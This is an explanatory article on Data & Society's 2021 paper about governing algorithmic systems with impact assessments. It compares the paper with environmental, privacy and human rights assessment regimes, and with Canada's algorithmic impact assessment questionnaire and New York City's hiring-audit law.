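# "Six Observations": Data &amp; Society's 2021 paper on governing algorithms through impact assessments

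## Impact assessments before algorithms, and how the authors compared them

An impact assessment is a structured account of how a project or system affects, or may affect, people or things of value, written so that others can act on it. US federal agencies have assessed roads, dams and pipelines this way since 1970, and later databases, while some companies commission human rights impact assessments. By the late 2010s, researchers and legislators wanted impact assessments for algorithmic decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, or helps staff make them. They called these algorithmic impact assessments, a name that has been used for quite different procedures.

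*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021), subtitled *Six Observations*, is a conference paper about what this borrowing involves. Its authors, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Emanuel Moss, Jacob Metcalf, Ranjit Singh and Madeleine Clare Elish, did most of the work at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. They compared older assessment regimes and drew six observations about where a regime for algorithms may fail. They deliberately did not recommend a design of their own.

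Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2020) posted a first version, *Governing with Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, on the working-paper archive SSRN. It is dated 24 April 2020, appeared there a month later, and does not list Singh as an author. The final version was published in May 2021 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The same five people published two companion works that year. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021), presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, sets out the theory. *Assembling Accountability*, a long Data & Society report, contains the worked cases. These two works support much of what the AIES paper only asserts.

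### Environmental assessment

The oldest model comes from the U.S. *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, cited here in its amended text of 2025. (Watkins and colleagues misname it the National Environmental *Protection* Act.) The Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. Granting a permit can count as an action, so the Act can also cover private mines and railways.

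Agencies first exclude whole categories of routine action from assessment. For other actions, if the agency foresees no significant effect or doesn't know what the effect will be, it writes an environmental assessment of at most 75 pages, which ends in a finding of no significant impact or a decision to study further. If the agency foresees a significant effect, it must issue a full environmental impact statement. It announces that it will prepare the statement, asks the public for comments, and consults every federal agency with jurisdiction or special expertise. The statement describes the foreseeable effects, the adverse effects that the agency cannot avoid, a reasonable range of alternatives (including no action), and any resources that the project would commit irreversibly.

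Congress has tightened the limits since "Six Observations" was published. Most environmental impact statements can now be no longer than 150 pages and take no more than two years. The law used to require them to cover "the environmental impact of the proposed action" (U.S. Congress, *42 U.S. Code § 4332*, 2015), but it now requires only "reasonably foreseeable" effects.

An official of the lead agency is responsible for the statement. A project's sponsor may draft it, but the agency must evaluate the draft independently. Copies go to the President, the public and the Council on Environmental Quality, an office the Act created, and the statement accompanies the proposal through the agency's own review. Watkins and colleagues place the process within the Environmental Protection Agency, but the Act does not name that agency, which is usually one of several commenters. This error affects the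 comparison because it suggests that a separate environmental agency makes the judgment. When the Army Corps of Engineers builds something itself, it writes the statement, reviews it and makes the decision, and the outside check comes from public comment and the courts.

With a private project the roles separate more cleanly. Data & Society describes a case of 2014 in which Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. It needed a permit from the Bureau of Land Management, and it hired consultants to study the site. Fieldworkers recorded the condition of air, soil and water, the vulnerable species and the archaeological remains. The consultants graded the likely impacts by severity, proposed mitigation, and compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau took public comments, weighed the findings against economic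 and energy goals, and issued the permit. (Data & Society calls the document an impact statement; the Bureau's own title for it was "Environmental Assessment", the shorter kind.)

The known weakness of this model is that an agency must study effects but need not avoid them. The Supreme Court settled the point in 1989, in a case about a ski resort on 3,900 acres of national forest in Washington State. According to LexPlug's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, the US Forest Service's statement listed ways to limit the damage, but many were suggestions for what state and local governments might do about development outside the site. An appeals court found an "affirmative duty" to work out the necessary measures before granting the permit, according to a summary by AASHTO, the association of state highway officials. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that a statement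 needs neither a final mitigation plan nor a worst-case analysis, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). An agency must still discuss mitigation before approving a project.

In 2025 the Court also narrowed what judges may demand of the study. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal regulator, had authorised an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. Environmental groups and a Colorado county objected that the Board had not taken a "hard look" at the impacts, in the words of the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's page on *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), it held that courts owe agencies substantial deference in such cases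 and that the Board did not have to consider upstream and downstream projects separate from the railway in time or place. The majority called the Act a "purely procedural statute", a phrase quoted by the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope*. Another firm, Perkins Coie, noted in *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* that a court that sends a defective study back for more work need not always suspend the project's approval in the meantime.

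The drafters deliberately left out a duty to avoid harm. Watkins and colleagues, following the scholar Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), recount that the drafters hoped disclosure alone would change what agencies built. Disclosure works better when somebody can sue over a bad study, and Data & Society credits decades of litigation with defining what an adequate study contains. Since *Seven County*, such lawsuits are a weaker check on agencies than they were when Watkins and colleagues drew the comparison with environmental assessment.

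### Privacy and data protection

Privacy impact assessments are mostly internal documents. US federal agencies write one when they launch or change a process that handles personal information. Staff document how the agency collects, stores and protects the data and check this against the applicable rules. Data & Society traces the requirement to the E-Government Act of 2002 and notes that agencies must publish the result. However, no outside body rules on the assessment. An agency that does the assessment badly risks embarrassment, or penalties under another law if data leaks.

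A regulator enforces the European version. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation whose use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and lists the risks and the measures against them. The organisation must seek the views of the people concerned, but only "where appropriate". If a high risk would remain despite the measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before processing the data.

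The AIES paper is misleading about who may read the document. Watkins and colleagues write that companies must provide these assessments "upon request" in the interest of user rights, which sounds as if any user could ask. The longer report correctly states that the authority can demand the document and the company decides whether anyone else sees it. The authority can also inspect premises, seize documents and impose fines, but the public may never learn what it read.

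Germany's coronavirus contact-tracing app is an example of the process. In 2020 the public health authority judged the planned app to be high-risk and assessed it. The assessors named possible attackers, including businesses, hackers and intelligence services, and described the possible damage as losses of confidentiality, transparency and similar goals. Data & Society reports in a footnote that the authority changed how the app handled data after a public outcry. The outcry included an open letter from scientists and a rival assessment that an interest group wrote and published unasked. Outsiders seem to have applied at least some of the pressure that the official procedure did not.

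### Human rights: Facebook in Myanmar

In the cases the authors studied, no law required companies to assess their effect on human rights. A company hires a consultancy, which bases its assessment on UN declarations and principles and reports to the company. In 2018 Facebook was under international pressure over its role in the violence in Myanmar, which had driven more than half a million Rohingya, a Muslim minority, to Bangladesh. The company commissioned a study from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy.

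BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) describes the steps its consultants took. Between May and September they read documents, interviewed Facebook staff and consulted about 60 affected people and other stakeholders during two visits to Myanmar, one of which was part of dialogues that Facebook managed. They started from the full list of internationally recognised rights and ranked the effects by how many people each could affect, how serious, reversible and likely it was, how closely Facebook was connected to it and how much influence the company had. They identified seven groups of rights as priorities, with security first. Facebook paid for the work and commented on a draft, but BSR kept editorial control.

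BSR's recommendations included a stand-alone human rights policy, regular public updates and a plan for Myanmar's 2020 elections. It called carrying them out "far more important than the assessment itself", but Facebook had no obligation to do so. The company chose to publish the report, and Warofka (2018), in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, accepted on its behalf that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to keep the platform from being used to incite violence offline. Facebook (2018) also agreed to publish more data on enforcement, and reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in one quarter.

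Critics thought BSR's report missed its subject. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that it "neatly sidesteps" the hard questions a UN fact-finding mission had raised about social media and mass atrocities. Metcalf and colleagues counted two mentions of genocide, neither about harm Facebook had done, and found no mention of the refugee crisis. BSR had stated that its report was not a fact-finding mission on human rights violations in Myanmar, and it did cite the UN mission's conclusion that serious crimes had occurred. But this defence supports the critics' objection, because it shows that a company and its consultant could agree, without anyone else having a say, on a scope that left out the event that had prompted the study.

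### Proposals for algorithms by 2020

Several others had tried to apply impact assessments to algorithms before "Six Observations" was written. Data & Society puts the legal scholar Andrew Selbst among the first, with a 2017 article on predictive policing. He wanted police forces to assess such software before buying it, partly so that they would have to learn what it did. In 2018 AI Now, a research institute in New York, developed a framework for public agencies in general, which made the assessment part of procurement. An agency about to acquire a decision system would have to account for it to the public, give wide access to the documents, and allow comment. Vendors would have to open their products to scrutiny to get the contract. Canada's federal government adopted a related idea in 2019 as a scored questionnaire.

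The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have applied to companies above a certain size that used data from regulated fields such as lending, housing and medicine. They would have had to assess their systems before deploying or selling them, and to assess those already in use. Companies could choose whether to publish the assessments, although litigants could obtain them in court. Metcalf and colleagues saw a gap in the bill because a regulator would require the assessment, but there was no place where anyone could examine it. The regulator would have power over companies while the public might never see the assessments, whereas the AI Now scheme lets the public read them but gives it little direct power over the vendor.

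### The authors' comparison

"Six Observations" compares impact assessments through historical reading. The authors surveyed bills, agency guidelines, finished impact statements and EU documents, then legal and sociological critiques of these, and finally proposals for assessing and auditing algorithms. They covered environmental, privacy, data protection, human rights and fiscal assessments, the last of which estimate how a building project will affect a city's budget. They say they chose these five because the harms they address resemble those of algorithms, and because of the institutions involved, and they concede that many other kinds exist. They conducted no interviews for this comparison and did not measure outcomes, so their evidence can show how regimes differ and how some have gone wrong, but not which arrangement prevents the most harm.

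"Six Observations" distinguishes *harm*, the adverse consequence a person experiences, from *impact*, which is what an assessment measures or describes as a stand-in for that harm. If a hiring algorithm makes more errors about women than about men, the difference in error rates is an impact, and the harm is the job that a qualified woman does not get. Environmental assessors estimate how much a project would change pollutant levels, while the harms are the illness and spoiled crops that people downstream experience. Fiscal assessment simplifies harms the most, as when consultants assessing a development in Menlo Park, California, in 2016 expressed schooling, street safety and jobs as effects on the city budget.

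Institutions need measurable stand-ins for harm because they can compare and act on numbers more easily than on effects on people's lives. But an organisation may improve the number without reducing the harm. Better accuracy alone does not solve this problem. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it errs, and Data & Society points out that it can also frighten people away from a protest when it works as its makers intended.

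The other distinction is between *actor* and *forum*. The authors take it from the political sociologist Mark Bovens, who in 2007 defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct, a forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. For algorithms, the actor is the organisation that builds or runs the system, and the forum must be able to demand changes to it. By this standard, a company's voluntary audit of its own product is not accountability, however thorough. In Myanmar, Facebook was formally both actor and forum. Metcalf and colleagues join the two distinctions in the term "co-construction", meaning that what counts as an impact depends on who has to answer for it, and that an effect must be defined before anyone can answer for it. Later, in *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), Metcalf, Singh and colleagues added the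 public as a third party, to whom the forum must answer, typically through lawsuits.

From the five regimes the authors derived ten "constitutive components", the features that anyone who sets up an assessment regime has to settle.

| Component | What it settles | Examples from the older regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | Why anyone must take the assessment seriously | A statute; UN principles |
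| Actors and forum | Who answers, and to whom | Driller and land agency; Facebook and itself |
| Catalyzing event | What sets the assessment off | A permit application; a public scandal |
| Time frame | Whether it comes before deployment (ex ante) or after (ex post) | Environmental: before; human rights: usually after |
| Public access | Who may read it | Everyone (environmental); the authority, on request (GDPR) |
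| Public participation | Who may contribute, and how | Comment periods; interviews |
| Method | How assessors foresee or trace effects | Field surveys; budget comparisons |
| Assessors | Who does the work, and how independently | Hired consultants; company staff |
| Impacts | Which stand-ins for harm count | Pollutant levels; tax revenue |
| Harms and redress | What people suffer, and what they can do about it | Illness; a lawsuit, the next election, or nothing |

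Watkins and colleagues write that these ten components appear consistently across the domains. That is true only if a component still counts when a domain lacks it. Human rights assessments have no mandated participation and no outside forum, and American privacy assessments have no single body that can act on them. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about a new regime, and Watkins and colleagues add that an algorithmic regime needs a stable answer to all ten.

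## The six observations and the arguments for them

Watkins and colleagues do not think a clever designer can avoid the failures they describe. They write that the path to a working regime "does not go around them, rather it goes through them". They take this attitude from the sociologist Michael Lynch, who wanted researchers to describe how people settle ethical questions in practice instead of judging decisions by moral principles.

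All six observations involve the difficulty of turning algorithmic harms into measurable impacts. These harms are often spread thinly across many people far from whoever built the system. Some come from experiments with a system's settings, as in social media feeds, and others from layered systems run by different organisations.

### What counts as an impact

Calling something an impact means saying that an organisation's action caused it. Older assessments limit in advance which impacts to consider, since privacy assessments cover privacy and environmental ones cover the environment. But algorithmic systems can keep acquiring new uses. Watkins and colleagues give the example of credit scores, which only loosely track a borrower's trustworthiness and which financial institutions wanted so they could resell slices of debt to one another. Landlords now use the scores to screen applicants, and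 insurers use them to set premiums. Someone assessing credit scores when they were new would have had little reason to consider housing.

Even when an effect is clear, its cause may lie in the training data, the model's design or the setting where people use it. Assessors cannot trace everything, and they tend to choose what they can count. They can estimate a building project's effect on a city's tax revenue more easily than its effect on a neighbourhood's sense of community. An assessment can therefore cover everything on its list and still miss harm that people suffer. Watkins and colleagues conclude that deciding what counts as an impact is an ethical choice, because it puts some people's concerns ahead of others'.

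The credit-score example does not quite prove this. It shows that a score's uses spread and that responsibility becomes hard to assign, but a law could require each landlord or insurer to assess its own use of the score. Data & Society's more practical advice is to identify the harms in a given sector before deciding how to measure them.

### When the assessment takes place

Before deployment (ex ante), assessors can only predict a system's effects from earlier uses of similar systems, test results and records of how the developers built it. After deployment (ex post), they can interview people, observe the system in use and measure outcomes, then try to work out what would have happened without it.

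Early assessment lets a developer change the design, and lets opponents object, before anyone is harmed. But the effects that nobody can predict may be the most important ones to observe, and they appear only once the system is in use. The timing is harder to choose for software because developers keep patching, updating and expanding it, so an assessment made at launch may soon be out of date. Watkins and colleagues therefore suggest that early assessments may be most useful as records of what the developers chose and why, which an investigator would need to explain a later failure, although many proposals treat them as safeguards.

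### Who deals with whom

An impact assessment law brings organisations into contact and shapes how they deal with each other. US environmental review puts advocacy groups and developers on opposing sides of a formal procedure, while human rights assessment leaves the company to decide what, if anything, to change.

These terms can shift. A consulting industry grew up to do the work environmental law created, and in many fields firms gradually take over compliance until they need only assure an agency that they have done it. Watkins and colleagues fear the same drift towards self-regulation for algorithms. One company's component often ends up in a second company's product, which a third company buys, and nobody has clearly defined what each is responsible for. The researchers want lawmakers to settle these relationships before writing them into regulation.

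Four of the five authors, with Emnet Tafese, later offered an explanation of the drift in *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022). They argue that a regulator that depends on developers to define and measure impacts will come to share the developers' priorities. This is why they bring in the public as a third party, through lawsuits. Under US environmental law, opponents of a project sue the agency that accepted the assessment, because suing the developer would require showing a more direct, material injury.

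### Taking part without having power

Public comments sometimes change what an agency does, and consultation can reduce mistrust. However, the institution running the process usually decides who counts as a stakeholder, and a group's power affects whether the institution notices it.

Watkins and colleagues describe several ways participation goes wrong. An organisation can stage it to look as if it cares about the people affected. Outsiders can game it, and the authors cite an investigation by New York's attorney general into fake comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission. It can also be extractive, drawing vulnerable people into a process that harms them or exposing their weaknesses to anyone who wants to exploit them.

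Some of the most effective public pressure came from outside any official process. The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and the Gender Shades project measured race and gender bias in commercial facial recognition. Both drew attention to algorithmic harms and encouraged companies to audit their own systems. Watkins and colleagues doubt that such audits give the public a part in governing algorithms generally.

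They say little about what would. Metcalf and colleagues give a fuller answer, access to documents and to courts, and show what happens without them. Black video makers sued Google and YouTube, alleging that YouTube discriminated by race when it flagged their videos, which hid the videos from minors and stopped them from earning money. As evidence, they cited Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who, they said, had complained about biased filtering tools at the company. The court said it could not know whether YouTube used the same tools and dismissed the discrimination claim for lack of evidence of intent. YouTube had no duty to document its software in a way that the plaintiffs could contest.

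### From findings to remedies

An impact assessment has an effect only if somebody acts on it. Environmental review depends on developers choosing a less damaging design or an agency ordering mitigation, while human rights assessment depends on the company being willing to act. Watkins and colleagues say that human rights assessments provide a remedy for people who have been harmed, but this is hard to reconcile with the Myanmar case, where Facebook was free to ignore every recommendation.

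Their more serious worry is that cost-benefit analysis can excuse severe harm to a few people when the total benefits are larger. Suppose a benefits agency's software saves each of a million claimants ten dollars' worth of time but wrongly cuts off 200 people at a cost of 20,000 dollars each. The gains of 10 million dollars exceed the losses of 4 million, so the system passes, even if some of the 200 lose their homes. The authors cite polluting developments near mostly minority communities, whose losses planners treated as acceptable given the wider benefits. They say a regime must determine when a project has to be altered or abandoned and how to enforce that, but they propose no threshold.

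### Room for alternatives

An assessor has to compare a system with either a different design or a world without it. Watkins and colleagues value this comparison because they regard machine learning models as proposals for how the world ought to be. As developers turn raw data into a finished product, their preferences become fixed in it. A community that learns of the plan in time can argue for an alternative, and the record may help people who sue later.

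This is the hopeful observation, but it depends on who can take part, whose interests the assessors must consider and what kinds of expertise they accept. A company can consider an alternative by comparing two versions of its own product, without asking whether anyone wants the product.

### How much do the observations claim?

Several of these claims are true almost by definition. The table classifies each claim and lists what finding would count against a stronger version that could be false.

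| Observation | Kind of claim | Finding that would count against a stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an impact is a choice | Conceptual: it follows from treating impacts as stand-ins for harm | Independent assessors of one system list the same impacts |
| Timing decides which impacts people can see | Partly logical, partly empirical | Early assessments foresee most of the harms that later appear |
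| Assessments structure relations between institutions | Too general to contradict, but the drift to self-regulation is empirical | Outsiders gain control as a regime ages |
| Participation is not accountability | Conceptual, given the authors' definition of accountability | Consultation alone regularly changes decisions |
| Assessing impacts does not by itself address harms | Conceptual | Operators regularly fix what assessors find, without compulsion |
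| Assessments invite alternatives | A statement of what is possible | Assessments almost never lead to a different design |

Watkins and colleagues concede that some of their warnings may seem intuitive, though an obvious warning can still be useful if people keep ignoring it. Their method cannot establish the stronger versions of these warnings, because they chose cases that illustrate each failure and did not search systematically for regimes that had avoided it. The credit score is also the only algorithm whose spread they follow in any detail, so most of the argument applies to software by analogy with dams, gas wells and corporate human rights work.

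Metcalf and colleagues' own later work contains a partial counterexample to the drift towards self-regulation. They report that lawsuits and public anger about polluting sites in disadvantaged areas led to an executive order directing US agencies to consider environmental justice. Outsiders gained influence within an established regime because they could go to court.

The refusal to prescribe also makes the paper less useful to legislators. Data & Society defends the refusal by arguing that assessment regimes are still evolving, that powerful interests contest them, and that affected communities should help shape them. It does require a regime to keep impacts close to harms, involve diverse participants in its design, and overcome the known failures of each component. These are sensible goals, but a legislator could not use them to decide between two draft bills, because they include no ranking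 of the failures and no guidance on what to give up when publicity and candour conflict.

Metcalf and colleagues dropped this restraint in 2022, when they recommended giving the public a right to review assessment documents, giving researchers access to them, and linking regulators with the bodies that set technical standards. Each recommendation is specific enough to write into a bill.

### What survives when firms bend the rules

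Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), starts from the problem that "Six Observations" leaves open. The legal scholar who had proposed assessing predictive policing software in 2017 now asked what an assessment law for private companies could achieve if the companies undermined it. (He is a former colleague of Elish, Metcalf and Moss, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.)

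In Selbst's account, such a law is meant both to make developers think about social effects while they can still change the design and to create a record from which regulators and the public can learn. Only the firms know enough to do the assessments, which gives them room to distort the results. Selbst concludes that early reflection "will only be effective in those organizations motivated by social obligation", but he thinks the record makes the law worthwhile whatever the firms' motives.

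Selbst explains the bending through "legal managerialism", the tendency of organisations to translate legal duties into the language of efficiency and risk. The sociologist Lauren Edelman traced this process in employment law, where firms respond to vague rules by setting up offices, trainings and procedures. These come to be seen as compliance, and judges eventually accept them as evidence of it, even if the workplace is no fairer. Vagueness makes this possible, so Selbst wants the law to specify which harms count and to require certain minimum outcomes, while leaving firms flexibility beyond those minimums. He admits that the more concrete the standards are, the more firms will do only what the law requires and treat the regulator as an opponent.

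A study he cites, by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, shows what a good record could contain. A company that found potential customers for car dealers wanted to stop dealers from leaving. It decided to improve the leads it sold, then to match each lead to the right dealer, and then to estimate who could get financing. Because its data gave credit scores only in overlapping 50-point ranges, it ended up predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500. None of these steps looks sinister by itself, and an outsider who saw only the finished model could not have reconstructed them.

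For this reason Selbst prefers open-ended questions to fixed ones. A regulator who learns that a system uses personal data still knows little about why the developers chose those data or what effects they expected. Fixed questions can also overlook the main problem with a system. He cites a satirical paper that assesses the fairness, accountability and transparency of an algorithm for choosing which elderly people to turn into food.

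Selbst argues that learning is still possible with partial compliance because similar firms face similar problems. Once enough of them have documented their choices honestly, further documents add less. That seems right for common technical difficulties but is less convincing for misconduct, since the firms that document honestly may be those with the least to hide. Selbst says that his hopes may be unwarranted. He also raises the political objection that reformers may get only one chance to legislate and could waste it on a stopgap.

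Selbst disagrees with Metcalf and colleagues about publicity. He expects secretive technology companies to write vaguer assessments if the public can read them, and would accept a regulator that reads them privately and publishes what it learns. Metcalf and colleagues expect that regulator to gradually adopt the industry's view unless the public can check its work. Both sides draw on Edelman, and Selbst grants that secrecy increases the risk of capture. The disagreement depends on how much more candid companies are when their assessments are private, which neither side has measured.

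### A classroom test

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) offers some direct evidence on whether completing an assessment changes how people think. It reports an exercise with 38 students in a university AI ethics course. In one 80-minute online class, students in teams of three or four played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and user representatives. Each team completed a real assessment template from the US CIO Council, Canada's Treasury Board or Microsoft. The imagined product was a lifelike video chatbot, either for general use or for screening job applicants.

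The students answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about generative AI | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Excitement about generative AI | 4.11 | 3.94 |
| Responsibility of machine learning experts | 4.24 | 4.50 |

Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product. Half changed their concern rating, and 15 of those 19 became more concerned. Concern rose by about 0.4 points with the American and Microsoft forms, but by less than 0.1 with the Canadian one.

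The students' written answers are more informative than the averages. After using Microsoft's template, five students added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody with another template did. Several who used the US form began to worry about children, whom only that form mentioned. This is the best evidence in either work that the impacts a form lists influence what assessors notice, although teammates filled in the forms together, so their views were not independent.

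The experiment cannot show much more than that. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and call their numbers suggestive. They had no comparison group that only discussed the chatbot for the same time, so discussion alone may explain some of the results. The students had chosen an ethics course and were already concerned, and nobody checked whether their views lasted. No student had a product to ship or a manager to answer to, so the study provides little evidence on whether Selbst is right to doubt early reflection inside firms.

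The students did find weaknesses in the forms. Some said that yes-or-no questions hid nuance, while others said that open questions depended too much on the imagination of whoever answered. Those assessing the general-purpose chatbot struggled because the forms were written as if a system's use were already known. One student noticed that an organisation filling in the Canadian template had to say whether it had procedures for handling problems, but could use in-house procedures, and that the template did not specify what these should contain.

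## What assessments and audits showed in Canada, New York and San José

Watkins and colleagues drew mostly on regimes that had nothing to do with algorithms. Canada's federal government, New York City and San José have assessed or audited algorithmic systems, so some of the observations can now be compared with practice. Canadian departments score their own systems with a questionnaire, New York employers must publish a bias audit, and researchers in San José asked residents what worried them.

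### Canada: a scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments that automate decisions must complete the form that Johnson and Heidari tried out with their students. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, updated in May 2026, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The score places the system in one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact, up to 25% of the risk points) to Level IV (very high impact, 76% or more). The level determines what the department must do next, including what kind of peer review it needs and how far humans must be involved in decisions.

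Good mitigation answers can lower a system's impact level. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score, so a score of 95 would fall to 80.75. If it earns less than 80%, the mitigation answers don't change the score.

| | With 61 mitigation points | With 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 77 available | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Risk score after any deduction | 95 | 95 − 14.25 = 80.75 |
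| Share of the 169 available | 56.2% | 47.8% |
| Level | III (high impact) | II (moderate impact) |

A single mitigation point moves this system down a level, even though its risk answers don't change. The same rule moves a system from Level IV to Level III if its original score was between 76% and about 88%.

Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department that earns the other 67 scores 87% and gets the deduction. It must still consult its own lawyers, but it can skip consulting the people whose benefits or visas the system will help decide. This fits the observation that taking part in an assessment gives people little power over it.

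The scoring also shows how a measured impact can differ from the harm it is meant to represent. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict for mitigation questions, but it makes a system look safer when the department can't answer a risk question. The list of impacts has also changed. An earlier version of the Secretariat's page describes 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) reported that officials had repeatedly revised the criteria and the scoring. Revision is sensible in a new regime, but it means a system's level may depend partly on when the department assessed it.

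The Canadian government largely agrees with Watkins and colleagues about the timing of assessments. The Secretariat acknowledges that risks are "difficult to fully anticipate" during development. Departments therefore complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. They publish the second result and review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change. Systems developed or bought before 24 June 2025 had to meet the amended rules by 24 June 2026, according to *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a preprint from a Canadian company that sells a compliance framework.

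Canada's example weakens one of the paper's observations, that assessing impacts does not by itself address harms. Unlike Facebook after the Myanmar study, a Canadian department has to meet the requirements attached to its system's impact level, and part of the Secretariat oversees compliance. But those requirements depend on a score that the department gives itself, and no score obliges it to abandon a system.

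Outsiders cannot easily tell how many departments comply. In November 2025 the government released its first register of federal AI systems, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full register. It has 409 entries from 42 departments and agencies, ranging from early projects to tools in daily use, and 86% of the systems are for internal use. Many of these may need no assessment, because the requirement covers automated decision systems and not AI in general. None of the register fields that Das and colleagues list records whether a system needed one. The Secretariat's page gives no total for published assessments, and subtracting such a total from 409 would not give the number of violations.

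Das and colleagues criticise the register more broadly. They read what departments wrote in it about staff discretion, training and uncertainty, and found that it mostly presents AI systems as reliable tools and hides the human judgement needed to run them. They call this "visibility without contestability". They studied only the register's text, so their findings show what the public can learn from the entries, not how well departments supervise their software.

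### New York: a published audit

New York City's Local Law 144 addresses the narrower question of whether hiring software favours some groups over others. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, sets out the duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers and employment agencies may not use an automated tool to help choose people for jobs or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about that audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

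The auditor, who must be independent, calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 / 40 = 0.75. That is below 0.8, the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US employment law for when a difference deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 may keep using the tool under that law, although someone could still bring a claim under other discrimination law.

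For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and check 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same software and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides whether the rules cover its use, and outsiders can't check. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

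It may also be cheaper for employers not to publish an audit. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, and they note that discrimination cases can cost much more. A published ratio could help someone bring such a case. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Most of the tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have had good reason not to post them, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. It gives some support to Selbst's expectation that companies will be less candid in public documents, but only by showing an incentive, since nobody saw what audits, if any, the other employers had.

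A good ratio can also hide a bad one. Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two jobs.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Job B | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.90 |

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in data from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately, leaving out those where too few applicants had stated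 their race. Of the 772 positions tested for Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a difference too large to attribute to chance. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The data predate the enforcement of Local Law 144 and did not come from its audits, but an audit that pools results across jobs could miss the same problem.

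Bommasani and colleagues also describe a harm that no impact ratio measures. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software recommended 4% for rejection every time, more than expected if the decisions were independent. Some employers used the same model, so a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the others. An employer that audits only its own hiring cannot detect this. It is a good example of the harms across several organisations that Watkins and colleagues described, and stronger evidence than their credit-score example because the researchers could follow the same applicants from one employer to the next.

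The city department was badly placed to enforce the law. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). It had received no new resources to fill that gap when the law passed. Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and said the department had not received a significant number of complaints.

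The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found one likely reason for that in a December 2025 audit of the first two years of enforcement. Auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One test caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

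The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations, where the department had found one problem. The possible violations concerned matters such as the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. None was proven, and they did not necessarily involve 17 different companies. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the review left out every employer that had published nothing.

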